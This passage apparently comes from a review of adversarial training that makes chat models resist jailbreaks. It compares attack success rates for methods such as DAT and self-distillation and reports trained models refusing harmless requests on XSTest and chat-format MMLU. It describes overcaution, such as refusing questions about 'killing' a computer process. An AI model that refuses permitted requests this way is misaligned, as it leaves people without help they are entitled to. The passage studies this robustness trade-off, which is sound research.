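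DAT looked weaker when Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) retested the released models in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 44% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the 36% and 18% that Hu's team had reported. Most of the difference comes from PAIR, which succeeded on 35% of requests against the Qwen model in the retest and on none in Hu's test. PAIR's strength depends on how the tester runs it, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

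Their own method trains on text attacks again. The model answers an attacked request, and training pulls its prediction at each token towards that of a frozen copy that saw the original request. This resembles the second term of TRADES with the clean predictions held fixed. The share of requests on which an attack succeeded fell to 8% on Llama-3-8B and 14% on Qwen2.5-14B. But each round of training involved about 228,000 attack attempts, so the method loses much of the computational saving that made continuous attacks attractive.

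They also found that DAT had mostly taught the Qwen model to repeat one sentence. Of its 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. Once an answer had begun with eight cooperative tokens, the model no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text. The model trained by self-distillation still refused in a substantial share of such cases.

### The cost in usefulness

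Chat models' equivalent of losing clean accuracy is mostly refusing harmless requests, which barely affects their scores on knowledge tests. Self-distillation lowered Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score only from 78.9% to 78.2%, but the share of XSTest requests the model answered fell from 84.0% to 31.2%. It refused 68% of harmless questions that use a word with a second, violent meaning, such as "killing" a computer process, up from 8%. XSTest figures are comparable only within a single study, since the original Llama-3-8B scored 98%, 66% and 80% in three different studies.

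Knowledge tests miss the problem partly because testers usually run them without the formatting that marks a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

Answer quality can also fall. Fu and Wang scored answers against those of an older reference model, with 50% meaning equal quality. CAT lowered Mistral-7B's score from 91.0% to 15.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91.1% to 77.1%. Mistral's score rose to 29.1% when they added a penalty on uneven singular values, but they also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain the gain. The same change made Llama-3.1-8B's answers worse.

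Including ordinary conversations in the training data keeps the model from refusing everything. After one round of self-distillation, Llama-3-8B answered 75.6% of XSTest requests when the data included these conversations and none when it didn't. A trainer can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training, because these methods usually store what they learn as a small correction to the original weights. Dékány and colleagues found that applying the MixAT correction at between half and full strength kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.
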